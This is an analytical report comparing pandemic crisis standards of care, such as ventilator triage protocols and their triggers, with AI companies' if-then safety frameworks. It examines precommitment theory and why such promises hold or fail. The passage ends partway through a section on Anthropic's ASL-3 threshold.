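# What pandemic crisis standards of care teach about if-then safety commitments in AI development

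## Hospital crisis rules and AI safety frameworks: how each works

Crisis standards of care (CSC) are rules for providing and allocating medical care when shortages make it impossible to give everyone normal care. US states and hospitals, and several other countries, wrote such rules before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly to decide who should get an intensive care bed or a ventilator if there were too few. The rules take effect only if a shortage reaches a stated point.

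Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI models have published documents of the same form, called frontier safety frameworks. These link levels of dangerous ability in a model to safeguards that the company promises to have ready, and in some cases to a halt in the model's release or development. Both the hospital rules and the AI frameworks are if-then commitments, promises made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. Hospitals had theirs during a pandemic in which the condition was met or nearly met. The AI commitments are newer and rest on much less experience, which is the main reason to compare the two.

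### Crisis standards of care

The Institute of Medicine (2009), then the health arm of the US National Academies, shaped the American approach. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the federal health department asked it for guidance that states could use, and a committee produced a letter report within weeks. The committee defined crisis standards of care as a substantial change in usual healthcare operations, and in the level of care it is possible to deliver, made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster. Under this definition, a state government formally declares the change, which gives specific legal powers and protections to the people who must allocate scarce resources.

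Hospital care falls on a continuum from conventional to contingency to crisis care. In conventional care, a hospital uses its usual space, staff and supplies. In contingency care it adapts them, for example by substituting a less familiar drug for one in short supply. Patients may face a slightly higher risk, but their care remains functionally equivalent to usual care. Crisis care begins when the hospital lacks the resources to provide equivalent care and the usual safeguards are no longer possible. In *Crisis Standards of Care*, the committee's vice-chair, Hanfling (2014), described the focus of care as shifting from the patient to the population at this stage.

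The committee wanted hospitals to put off crisis care for as long as possible by preparing early and by conserving and sharing supplies. But once a shortage was real, it regarded the move to crisis care as a "forced choice", because a hospital that carried on as normal would very likely cause more death and illness.

The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012) expanded the letter into seven volumes of guidance and templates, with state health departments in the lead. It also gave planners clearer terms. An indicator is a measurement or prediction that warns that crisis care may become necessary. A trigger is evidence that austere conditions already prevail, so crisis practices will be required. The Institute was slightly less firm about the declaration than it had been in the letter, writing that crisis standards "will usually follow" a formal declaration or recognition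 by the state.

There is some tension in this design because shortage deepens by degrees, while a legal declaration is either in force or not. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19* (2022), Hanfling described crisis standards as a continuum, not a switch.

States took up the guidance unevenly. In a small, informal survey of local health officials before the 2012 report, half had not heard of the 2009 letter. When COVID-19 arrived, *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) searched for every state's plan and found 31 that qualified, 18 of them specific to pandemic influenza. Twenty-two dealt with legal authority. Only 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility, so about half of the published plans left it unclear when they would apply or who would decide.

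### One patient under a ventilator protocol

The triage protocol in a CSC plan ranks patients for a scarce resource. Protocols vary, but many derive from a model policy that the University of Pittsburgh developed in March 2020. NCHA's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020), for example, adapts that policy. Pittsburgh revised the policy in April 2021 as *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency*.

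A hypothetical patient, a 50-year-old woman with pneumonia, needs a ventilator to breathe. Her hospital follows the Pittsburgh design but uses the SOFA score to measure how ill she is. Such scores were common in planning before COVID-19, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Template Hospital CSC Resource Allocation Annex*, a federal planning aid.

Under this policy, a hospital ranks patients only after two conditions are met. Demand must have overwhelmed critical care capacity, or be about to, despite all appropriate steps to expand it, and robust efforts to transfer patients to other hospitals in the region must have failed. The policy does not require a state declaration, so a hospital could apparently begin triage on its own finding. This differs considerably from what the Institute of Medicine had in mind in 2009.

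A triage officer makes the decision instead of her own doctor. The officer is normally an experienced critical care or emergency physician, supported by a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. The University of Pittsburgh separated the roles to make decisions more objective, to keep doctors from having to weigh their own patient against everyone else's, and to limit clinicians' moral distress. The sample hospital plan that the Institute of Medicine published in 2012 also has the treating doctor first check that the patient wants the ventilator, and says the triage team should ideally not know anyone's opinion about her quality of life or her value to society.

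Some protocols could exclude her at this point. Under SCHA's *Allocation of Scarce Resources During Public Health Emergency*, a US hospital protocol, the team checks each patient against inclusion and exclusion criteria, and a patient who meets an exclusion criterion is not considered for the resource. Pittsburgh's protocol has no exclusion criteria. Everyone who would ordinarily be eligible for intensive care remains eligible, and supply determines how many receive it. Its planners argued that excluding people sends the message that their lives are not worth saving. They also thought fixed exclusions were too rigid for a pandemic, when the number of free ventilators may change from week to week.

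The team then scores how ill she is using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It assigns 0 to 4 points each to the lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and brain, with more points for worse failure, for a total of 0 to 24. A higher total is meant to indicate a higher risk of death, but how well it does so is seriously disputed.

To score the kidneys, for example, clinicians measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A level of 1.2 to 1.9 milligrams per deciliter earns one point, 2.0 to 3.4 earns two, and 3.5 to 4.9 earns three. A level above 5, or producing no urine, earns four. The woman's level is 2.5, so she gets two points. If her lungs add three, her circulation one, and the other systems none, her SOFA total is six.

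The team then converts that total into priority points on Pittsburgh's scale of 1 to 8, where a lower number means higher priority. Suppose a SOFA total of 6 converts to two points.

Under the 2021 policy, she would receive additional points for other illness only if clinicians expected an end-stage condition to kill her within a year, even if she survived the pneumonia. She has diabetes, but nobody expects it to kill her that soon, so her score stays at two. The policy doesn't distinguish between patients expected to live longer than a year, so a patient with three years to live ranks equally with one who has thirty. The University of Pittsburgh also gives heightened priority to frontline essential workers and allows a correction for people from the most disadvantaged neighborhoods, but neither applies to her.

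A score of two should put her in the highest of three color-coded priority groups. The hospital works through the groups until the ventilators run out. Now suppose that one ventilator is left, and that an 80-year-old man with the same score arrived an hour before she did. What happens next depends on the protocol:

- Under the Pittsburgh policy she gets the ventilator, because a large difference in age breaks the tie in favor of the younger patient.
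- Under the Institute of Medicine's sample plan he gets it, because the rule for patients with an essentially equal prognosis is first come, first served.
- Under the *Crisis Care Triage Algorithm* (2022), a flowchart for hospital triage, staff would draw at random with a blinded tool.

A doctor or family may have a brief chance to object to a decision that goes against the patient. In the sample plan, they have 15 minutes to ask for reconsideration of a ventilator decision, and only if they have new, objective information that the patient's prognosis is better than the team thought.

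A patient who is given a ventilator may later lose it. The team reassesses patients at 48 and 96 hours under the SCHA protocol, and at least every 48 to 72 hours under the *Crisis Care Triage Algorithm*. Pittsburgh sets no fixed interval and bases the timing on the usual course of the disease and the supply of beds. If the woman improves, she stays on the ventilator until the next review. If she deteriorates so far that she has very little chance of survival, the team withdraws critical care, and staff focus on relieving her symptoms and supporting her and her family.

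### If-then commitments in AI

Holden Karnofsky set out the AI counterpart in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, published in September 2024. He credited the term "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper, but had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The basic formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays the model's deployment, its development, or both.

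Karnofsky worked through one example in detail. The capability that triggers the commitment, which he called a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person probably has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

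If a model has this capability, its developer must meet two requirements. First, the developer may deploy the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, because users can often talk a model out of its training to refuse dangerous requests (jailbreaking). Second, the developer must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to get at them, because anyone who obtains them may be able to undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky thought that in practice this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

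This proposal was about future systems, and in 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the tripwire. He also reserved if-then commitments for risks that are hard to address. Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explained that there is no clear need for such a commitment when quick and cheap measures can remove a risk, because the developer can take them as soon as the risk looks plausible.

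Three companies had already published frameworks along these lines between late 2023 and mid-2024, and the Carnegie Endowment primer compares them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out "AI safety levels", loosely based on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. More capable models required stricter levels, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not meet the requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it rated medium or below after mitigation, and would develop it further only if it rated high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" but did not tie particular mitigations to them, leaving the company to choose case by case. It included a pause as a possibility, with additional precautions as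 an alternative. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would define when a severe risk became "intolerable" and would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below that threshold. More organizations joined the commitments later.

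Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model meets the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if tests indicate that it could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may not deploy the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

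A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat would cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. At this level, the company needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Not all of the frameworks contain the full if-then formula. METR's review of 12 policies, cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, according to *Frontier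 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats if-then commitments as a key part of company frameworks, and laws in the European Union and California increasingly require companies to have such a framework.

### The parts they share

The table below compares the two kinds of rule part by part. The comparison is original to this report, and it fits some parts better than others. The responses work in opposite directions, since a hospital in crisis gains permission to withhold care it would normally provide, while an AI company that reaches a threshold accepts new restrictions. The criteria are the loosest match, because a triage team uses them to rank people and an AI company uses them to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

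| Part | Hospital crisis rules | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Demand exceeds critical care capacity, and expansion and transfers have not closed the gap | Tests indicate that a model has reached, or is near, a capability threshold |
| Declaration | The state government, in the Institute of Medicine's 2009 model; under some policies, apparently the hospital | The company itself; at OpenAI, leadership decides on the advice of an internal group |
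| Response | A triage team allocates ventilators and beds | Stronger safeguards and security, and in some frameworks a halt to deployment or development |
| Criteria | Severity score, other illness, tie-break | The standard that safeguards must meet |
| Revision | States and hospitals rewrite their plans, sometimes during the emergency | Each company rewrites its own framework |
| Legal force | A declaration brings legal powers and protections for staff | Largely voluntary, with growing legal requirements |

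## Why decide in advance, and what makes the promise hold

A hospital or an AI company that makes an if-then commitment gives up some of its freedom to wait until the shortage or the dangerous model arrives and then do whatever seems best. Economists and philosophers have given several reasons for doing this, and have also explained why such promises often fail just when they matter.

### Binding a later self

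Precommitment means limiting one's future choices because one expects to be tempted or pressed to choose badly. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore any order to release him.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, used the example of a hotel room to distinguish this from ordinary planning. One traveler expects to want the late movie, is content with that, and asks for a room with a television. Another expects the same but wishes now not to watch it, so they ask for a room without a television and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Both foresee the same wish, but only the second traveler is trying to keep themselves from acting on it.

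Here, a plan prepares for a later choice but normally leaves the decision to what people prefer at the time. A prediction can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise. A statement of intent tells others what someone means to do, but leaves that person free to do something else without penalty. A precommitment removes an option or makes it less attractive. A triage plan or a safety framework could be any of these, whatever its title. A company that expects to have safeguards ready has made a prediction. If it promises to hold back the model until they are ready, and would face consequences for breaking that promise, it has made a precommitment.

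All this assumes that the earlier judgment should override the later one. Schelling's opening case is Captain Ahab, who begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterize his severed leg. Hardly anyone thinks they should have obeyed. Other cases are harder, and Schelling admitted to a bias in judging them, because he wrote only when awake and so left out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. People who write crisis plans and safety frameworks share Schelling's bias, since they write before the shortage or the model exists, and those who must later act may know more than they did.

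The political theorist Jon Elster came to doubt the analogy for a different reason. Many writers have described constitutions as a way for a people to protect itself from its own unwise decisions. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who likened a king bound by his own laws to Ulysses at the mast. In the preface, Elster credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind. Seip had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and noted that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

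Seip's remark fits both kinds of rule fairly well. State planners write crisis standards that bind doctors at the bedside. Executives who sign a safety framework bind their successors, and also their competitors if regulators copy the framework.

### Why the best rule stops being best

Binding oneself in advance can be useful even without temptation. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argued that discretion can produce worse results than a rule even when policymakers share the public's goals and know exactly what their actions will do. This answered an objection that, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, advocates of fixed monetary rules had long faced, which was that the authorities can adopt any good policy by discretion, so a rule adds nothing.

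One of their examples is a flood plain, where the best outcome is that nobody builds. Once houses stand there, however, the best remaining choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. It changes nothing if the government announces that it will never build levees, because everyone knows what it will prefer when the time comes. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

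The general argument needs only two periods. A government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already settled, so a government choosing the best π₂ at that point leaves out this term:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

Here S is social welfare, and X₁ and X₂ are the functions that give the public's decisions. The factor outside the brackets is the effect of expected later policy on what people do earlier. The expression inside is the effect of that earlier behavior on welfare, both directly and through x₂. Choosing policy again in the second period gives the best result only if one of the two is zero. On the flood plain neither is, because the prospect of levees leads people to build, and the building is costly. Economists call this problem time inconsistency,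 which means that a policy that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the government has to carry it out.

An AI company can face a similar problem. Suppose it has trained a dangerous model and its safeguards are not ready. The money is already spent and customers are waiting, so release may look like the best choice left. If staff expect leadership to release the model anyway, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that one original aim of responsible scaling policies was to act as a "forcing function". He hoped that a company that had called it unsafe to train a given model without certain protections would try very hard to have them in place.

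The hospital case fits less well, because expecting a generous triage rule doesn't make people sick. The nearest equivalent is that a hospital may buy fewer spare ventilators if it expects the state to excuse crisis care. That risk is a reason to set strict conditions for entering crisis care, but it offers little guidance on how to rank patients once crisis care begins.

### The case for early rules, and the objections

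The practical case for advance rules starts from the claim that people judge worse and less consistently under pressure. *Another lesson from the pandemic*, in Becker's Hospital Review, is a firsthand account from a New York City hospital in the spring of 2020. The hospital came very close to activating crisis standards, and staff discovered that New York State had not defined any. They were opening new beds and improvised intensive care units every day while wondering how they would choose among patients if these ran out. The writer concluded that a crisis is no time to improvise, and knew of doctors still traumatized by having had to.

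This testimony is about distress and does not show that doctors choose better with a rule than without one. The writer also expected very painful decisions in Idaho and Alaska, which did have standards. The claim about consistency is easier to defend. Staff who use the same protocol should rank a given patient in about the same way, even if the protocol is mediocre. That benefit shrinks when neighboring hospitals use different protocols, as in the dispute over the last ventilator involving the 50-year-old woman and the 80-year-old man.

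Pressure also differs in a company, where an executive deciding whether to delay a product may be rested and clear-headed but still have a commercial incentive not to delay it. Kydland and Prescott explicitly said that the case for rules does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Hospital planners dealt with pressure partly by giving the decision to a triage officer. At an AI company, the leaders who feel the commercial pressure usually make the decision themselves.

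Another argument for deciding in advance is that people have time, while things are calm, to state their reasons in public and hear objections. Becker's Hospital Review called for a national conversation about rationing, including whether scores such as SOFA treat vulnerable patients fairly. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case for AI. When a company publishes a commitment, test designers can see what to measure, and the company can work out when its security and misuse protections must be ready. Outsiders can criticize the commitment, and regulators can later adopt the parts that work.

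But the calm period best suited to writing a rule is also one in which it is easy to do nothing, because few people feel they have to act. The New York writer thought states had avoided the subject because it was unpleasant and the need seemed remote. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the old prayer, "Give me chastity and continence, but not yet," and counts postponement among the temptations that people bind themselves against.

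Agreement may also be easier before anyone knows who will lose. Kydland and Prescott suggested that a majority of workers might rationally accept a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because owners save more when their wealth is secure, which raises wages. Lohmann (2003) made the related point in *Why Do Institutions Matter* that a political party gains from limits on whoever governs if it may later be out of power. In a pandemic, the equivalent is a citizen who does not yet know whether she will need the last ventilator.

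Karnofsky relied on a different kind of uncertainty, about whether and when AI will become dangerous. People who think dangerous AI is imminent can support an if-then commitment because they expect it to bring protections soon, while people who think it distant or impossible can support the same commitment because they expect it to require little beyond testing. This is a clever basis for a compromise, but probably a fragile one, because if the trigger is met early, the skeptics will find that they agreed to far more than they thought.

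The hospital version also has a weakness, because older people and people with serious chronic conditions can read a draft protocol and see that it may rank them low. They don't know whether they will fall ill, but they have already lost some of the uncertainty that is supposed to make agreement easier.

### Rules written before the facts

All of these arguments face the objection that a rule written early lacks the facts that arrive later. Lohmann described this difficulty as deep uncertainty: policymakers may not know which variables will matter, let alone their values. For example, most of the US state pandemic plans that Romney and colleagues found were specific to influenza, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus.

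Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepted much of this objection. He described early if-then commitments as a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company tries out and then improves. Researchers might not be able to establish how much an AI system could help someone build a weapon until such systems exist, when the danger may already be serious. He thought the realistic alternative to a vague early commitment was no risk management until the science matured, which could take decades. He also thought some precautions would help against dangers nobody had yet identified, and his main example was strong security for model weights. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge of how much latitude companies should have.

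His answer deals well with bad drafting, but it makes the promise less binding. A company that can rewrite its promise whenever it learns something can also rewrite it whenever the promise becomes expensive, and outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened. Kydland and Prescott instead wanted simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and a slow process for changing them. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

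They did allow faster changes in emergencies. That exception is sensible for monetary policy, but crisis standards of care apply only in emergencies, so it would cover every occasion on which the rule matters. A possible compromise is to revise freely until the trigger is near and slowly after that, which works only if people can tell how near it is.

### What gives a promise force

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how someone can make a promise or threat believable when everyone knows they would rather not carry it out. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is not enough, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying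 more would now gain him less than $4,000 on the house and lose him $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can believe his refusal.

Most institutions cannot make such a bet, and pledge their reputation instead. Schelling pointed out that this works only if the audience can find out both what an institution promised and what it then did. Vague limits also weaken the pledge, because they let whoever made it decide that the time to act has not come. He used the word "casuistry" for reinterpreting a commitment so that a retreat appears consistent with it.

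Law, like reputation, can make a promise credible. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of corporations, and Schelling described it as the power to make a promise. Nobody would lend money to a firm they could not take to court.

Lohmann called the political penalty for breaking a commitment an audience cost. She compares a couple who discuss marriage in a restaurant with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives. The first couple can later disagree about what, if anything, they promised, while the second has witnesses and a clear understanding of what would break the promise. In her account, policymakers who create an institution also choose its audience, and that audience has to care, notice a breach and be able to punish it.

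Schelling also advised breaking one large commitment into smaller ones. Recipients may not believe a donor who threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, since ending it would hurt the donor too. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to carry out, and each cut makes the threat of the next more credible. This is a reason to prefer staged responses, such as moving to contingency care before crisis care, over a single drastic step at one threshold.

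### An illustrative model

A small model brings these conditions together. The numbers are invented and have no unit. An actor carries out its promise if

h + qL ≥ c

where h is the harm to itself that it averts by acting, q is the chance that others notice a breach, L is the loss it suffers if they do, and c is the cost of acting. If h alone exceeds c, the actor would do the right thing anyway and needs no promise. If L is zero, the promise adds nothing to the actor's existing reasons. Precommitment makes a difference only between these cases, where qL closes the gap.

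| Situation | h | q | L | c | h + qL | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 11.6 | Holds |
| Ambiguous trigger | 2 | 0.3 | 12 | 10 | 5.6 | Fails |
| Strong competition | 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 20 | 11.6 | Fails |
| Ambiguous trigger, larger penalty | 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 11 | Holds |
| Ambiguous trigger, cheaper action | 2 | 0.3 | 12 | 5 | 5.6 | Holds |

With a clear trigger, the promise holds by a small margin, and it would fail if q fell below two-thirds. An ambiguous trigger can easily push q that low, because the actor can argue that the condition never occurred and observers cannot prove otherwise. The promise can then fail even if the actor is as honest and well-meaning as before.

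Competition is harder to fix, because when c rises to 20, even certain detection gives a total of only 14. Competition may also reduce h, which the table leaves at 2, because holding back a model averts less harm if a rival is about to release a similar one.

A larger penalty may make a promise more likely to hold, but it also discourages people from promising. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identified the losses from reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong exchange-rate commitments. A company that writes its own framework can likewise keep L small by promising little. Another approach, shown in the last row of the table, is to make the promised action easier to carry out. For hospitals, legal protection for staff who follow a triage protocol could do this, since fear of a lawsuit is part of what makes withdrawing a ventilator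 hard.

The model leaves out harm to anyone other than the actor. If a company releases an AI system that helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will be people outside the company, but h includes only the company's own share of the damage. An actor can therefore break a promise that society would badly want it to keep. It could also keep a promise that new facts have made harmful, because the penalty for breaking it is high.

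### Escape clauses

An escape clause is meant to allow justified breaches of a promise without encouraging unjustified ones. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models one for central banks. A politician who cannot credibly promise low inflation appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the politician. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little when the economy suffers a severe shock. The politician therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty for using it.

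In ordinary times, the politician would lose more than they gained by dismissing the banker, so the banker can ignore the politician's wishes. In an extreme shock, dismissal would be worthwhile for the politician. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough to keep the job. The banker therefore departs from the rule only when a great deal is at stake, and in the model the politician never actually dismisses the banker.

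In her 2003 article, Lohmann added that some audiences can forgive a breach that circumstances justify. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its monetary targets, but it explained why to specialists who followed it closely, and its reputation did not suffer. Voters can impose a much larger penalty, but they know less and are more likely to punish every breach alike. Like the specialists, an AI company's technical critics may be able to tell whether an excuse is good, but they lack voters' power to remove people from office.

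The escape clause that Karnofsky proposed for AI companies in 2024 would let a company stop adhering to its commitments if a developer that did not follow them came close to building more capable models. Once that condition is met, the company faces no penalty for leaving, whereas a politician in Lohmann's design always faces one and so leaves the rule only for a large enough reason. In a voluntary framework, the company itself would also normally judge whether the condition has been met. Schelling had warned that loopholes weaken a threat if the other side can see them. Hiding them doesn't help a company for long either, because an audience that never heard of the exception will treat its use as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2026 post recalled Anthropic employees describing the company's policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold it to.

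Competition was also the main justification when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the argument as a collective action problem, in which each developer might prefer that all of them hold back but loses by doing so alone. In the model, this is the row where c is 20. If c is mostly lost sales, the promise was supposed to withstand that pressure. If a pause would hand the lead to a less careful developer and leave the public no safer, a good escape clause would allow the company to continue. The company has the best information about which case it is in, but it also has the most to gain from wrongly concluding that it is in the second.

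## The trigger: setting a threshold and recognising it

An if-then commitment works only if people can tell when its condition is met. Hospital planners had studied this problem for years before COVID-19, and many of their thresholds still failed. AI companies had a similar problem in 2025, when their models came close to thresholds for biological weapons and the available tests could not show whether the models had crossed them.

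### Indicators and triggers

The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), part of a toolkit for disaster planners, builds on the distinction between an indicator, which warns of a shortage, and a trigger, which calls for a change in care. The waiting time in an emergency department, for example, is an indicator. It becomes a trigger if the hospital has a rule to call in more staff once the wait exceeds a set number of hours.

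Some triggers are scripted, meaning frontline staff can act on them immediately with little analysis. If a hospital unit catches fire, for example, they move the patients to the next smoke-free compartment. The toolkit also shows how an ambulance agency might calculate a scripted trigger. The agency staffs 15 ambulances, of which about five are free at any moment, and each can carry two patients in a disaster. It can move ten people in the first wave, so it activates its disaster plan when more than ten people are seriously injured.

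Other triggers need expert judgment, even when the event looks obvious. In 2011 one storm system produced tornadoes in Joplin, Missouri, and Minneapolis. Joplin went straight to contingency and crisis measures, but no hospital in Minneapolis activated its disaster plan, because early reports indicated mostly minor injuries.

A script can also leave out what people care about most. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, the World Health Organization delayed declaring a pandemic for some time, although the outbreak met all of its criteria, because the disease was not very severe. The Institute of Medicine cited this as a warning against scripting too tightly when there is time to think. The delay may well have been sensible, but applying a severity test that was not in the criteria is the kind of departure that makes a commitment hard to trust.

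### Why hospital thresholds misfired

According to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a National Academy of Medicine review of the pandemic experience, crisis plans relied on a state declaration largely because planners assumed that ventilators and many other life-saving resources would run short at the same time. Instead, protective equipment ran critically short early on, usually without any formal state action. Later, many places had too few staff and too little dialysis capacity, and some hospitals struggled to supply enough oxygen. These shortages came and went in waves and hit some hospitals much harder than others, so it was hard to tell when a crisis had begun or ended.

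Planners had anticipated some of this. Arizona's plan, which Romney and colleagues singled out for its well-defined indicators and triggers, covered protective equipment and medication. It also mentioned that staff might be ill, have family obligations or be reluctant to come to work. It was harder to say how severe each shortage had to be to count as a crisis.

A ventilator shortage is easier to recognize than a dialysis shortage. A patient who needs a ventilator either gets one or does not, but a hospital can shorten each dialysis session and treat more people with the same machines. For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 clinicians during the second year of the pandemic. A clinician in Minnesota described a plan to run continuous dialysis for 12 hours on and 12 hours off. The clinician called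 this rationing, then immediately decided it wasn't.

Staffing is elastic too, and it may matter more than beds. *Targeted Minimal Staff-to-Patient Ratios Are Unachievable*, a survey of German intensive care units, describes trained staff as the most limited resource of the pandemic. German rules require at least one nurse for every 2.5 intensive care patients by day and every 3.5 by night. If a unit goes from two patients per nurse to three and then four, the danger to its patients grows even though the number of beds stays the same.

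According to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, state-level thresholds such as "no ICU beds remaining" generally failed for two reasons. First, hospitals could often adapt and keep providing contingency care after the count reached zero. Second, some hospitals had crossed the threshold while others had not, so a single statewide figure didn't accurately describe either group.

A hypothetical example shows both problems. Hospitals A and B each have 20 intensive care beds, all occupied, so both report zero free beds. Each also has eight monitored spaces in its surgical recovery unit and seven spare ventilators. Hospital A has just canceled routine surgery, which frees three nurses trained to look after two intensive care patients each. Hospital B canceled surgery weeks ago and is already using the nurses this freed to cover for sick colleagues. Hospital A can therefore take six more patients,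 and Hospital B can take none, because each is limited by its supply of nurses.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Free intensive care beds reported | 0 | 0 |
| Extra monitored spaces | 8 | 8 |
| Spare ventilators | 7 | 7 |
| Extra patients that nurses can cover | 6 | 0 |
| Extra patients the hospital can take | 6 | 0 |

Hospital A could treat four more patients in contingency care. The same four patients would put Hospital B in crisis unless it could transfer them. A rule that starts crisis care at zero free beds would therefore start it too early at A and possibly too late at B.

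A third hospital, C, has four free beds. The three hospitals together report four, so the state does not cross its threshold, although B cannot take anyone. If C then fills up, the total falls to zero and the state crosses its threshold, even though A still has room for six patients.

The Institute of Medicine anticipated much of this in its 2013 toolkit, so states that relied on a simple bed count were ignoring advice that was already several years old. The toolkit warned that statewide figures can show free beds while some hospitals are overwhelmed, and that a count of zero ventilators may leave out transport ventilators and anesthesia machines. It advised hospitals not to begin triage automatically at zero. The hospital's command team should first find out how soon more equipment could arrive, whether other hospitals could take patients, and whether staff could ventilate patients by hand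 in the meantime.

Even the counts were unreliable. Some hospitals reported only staffed beds as available, while others included unstaffed ones. A clinician in California told Butler and colleagues that managers had created extra intensive care beds without consulting enough of the people who would use them, and that the layout of one room kept staff from seeing the monitors. An administrator could count that room as capacity even if a nurse considered it unsafe.

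Proposals since then have favored regional thresholds based on what hospitals can do. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care Considerations* (2024) notes that there is often no clear line between severe contingency care and mild crisis care. It recommends that the hospitals in a region agree on common triggers and the action each should prompt. Possible criteria include critically ill patients waiting for a bed, delayed care, changed staffing ratios and the rationing of life-saving treatment. *Integrating Primary Health Care into Flexible Surge Capacity*, a literature review, also recommends judging whether a health system can still function rather than relying on hospital occupancy alone. It recommends activating help in stages, but found no validated threshold for the kind of surge capacity it examined.

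These measures are closer to what matters for patients but easier to dispute. Hospitals and regulators could argue for days about whether a delay in care is serious enough to count. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see a breach, and anyone can see when a bed count has reached zero.

### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Capability thresholds in AI were vague from the start, partly because companies wrote them before they had much to measure. The most important in 2025 was Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. The definition does not specify how much help is significant.

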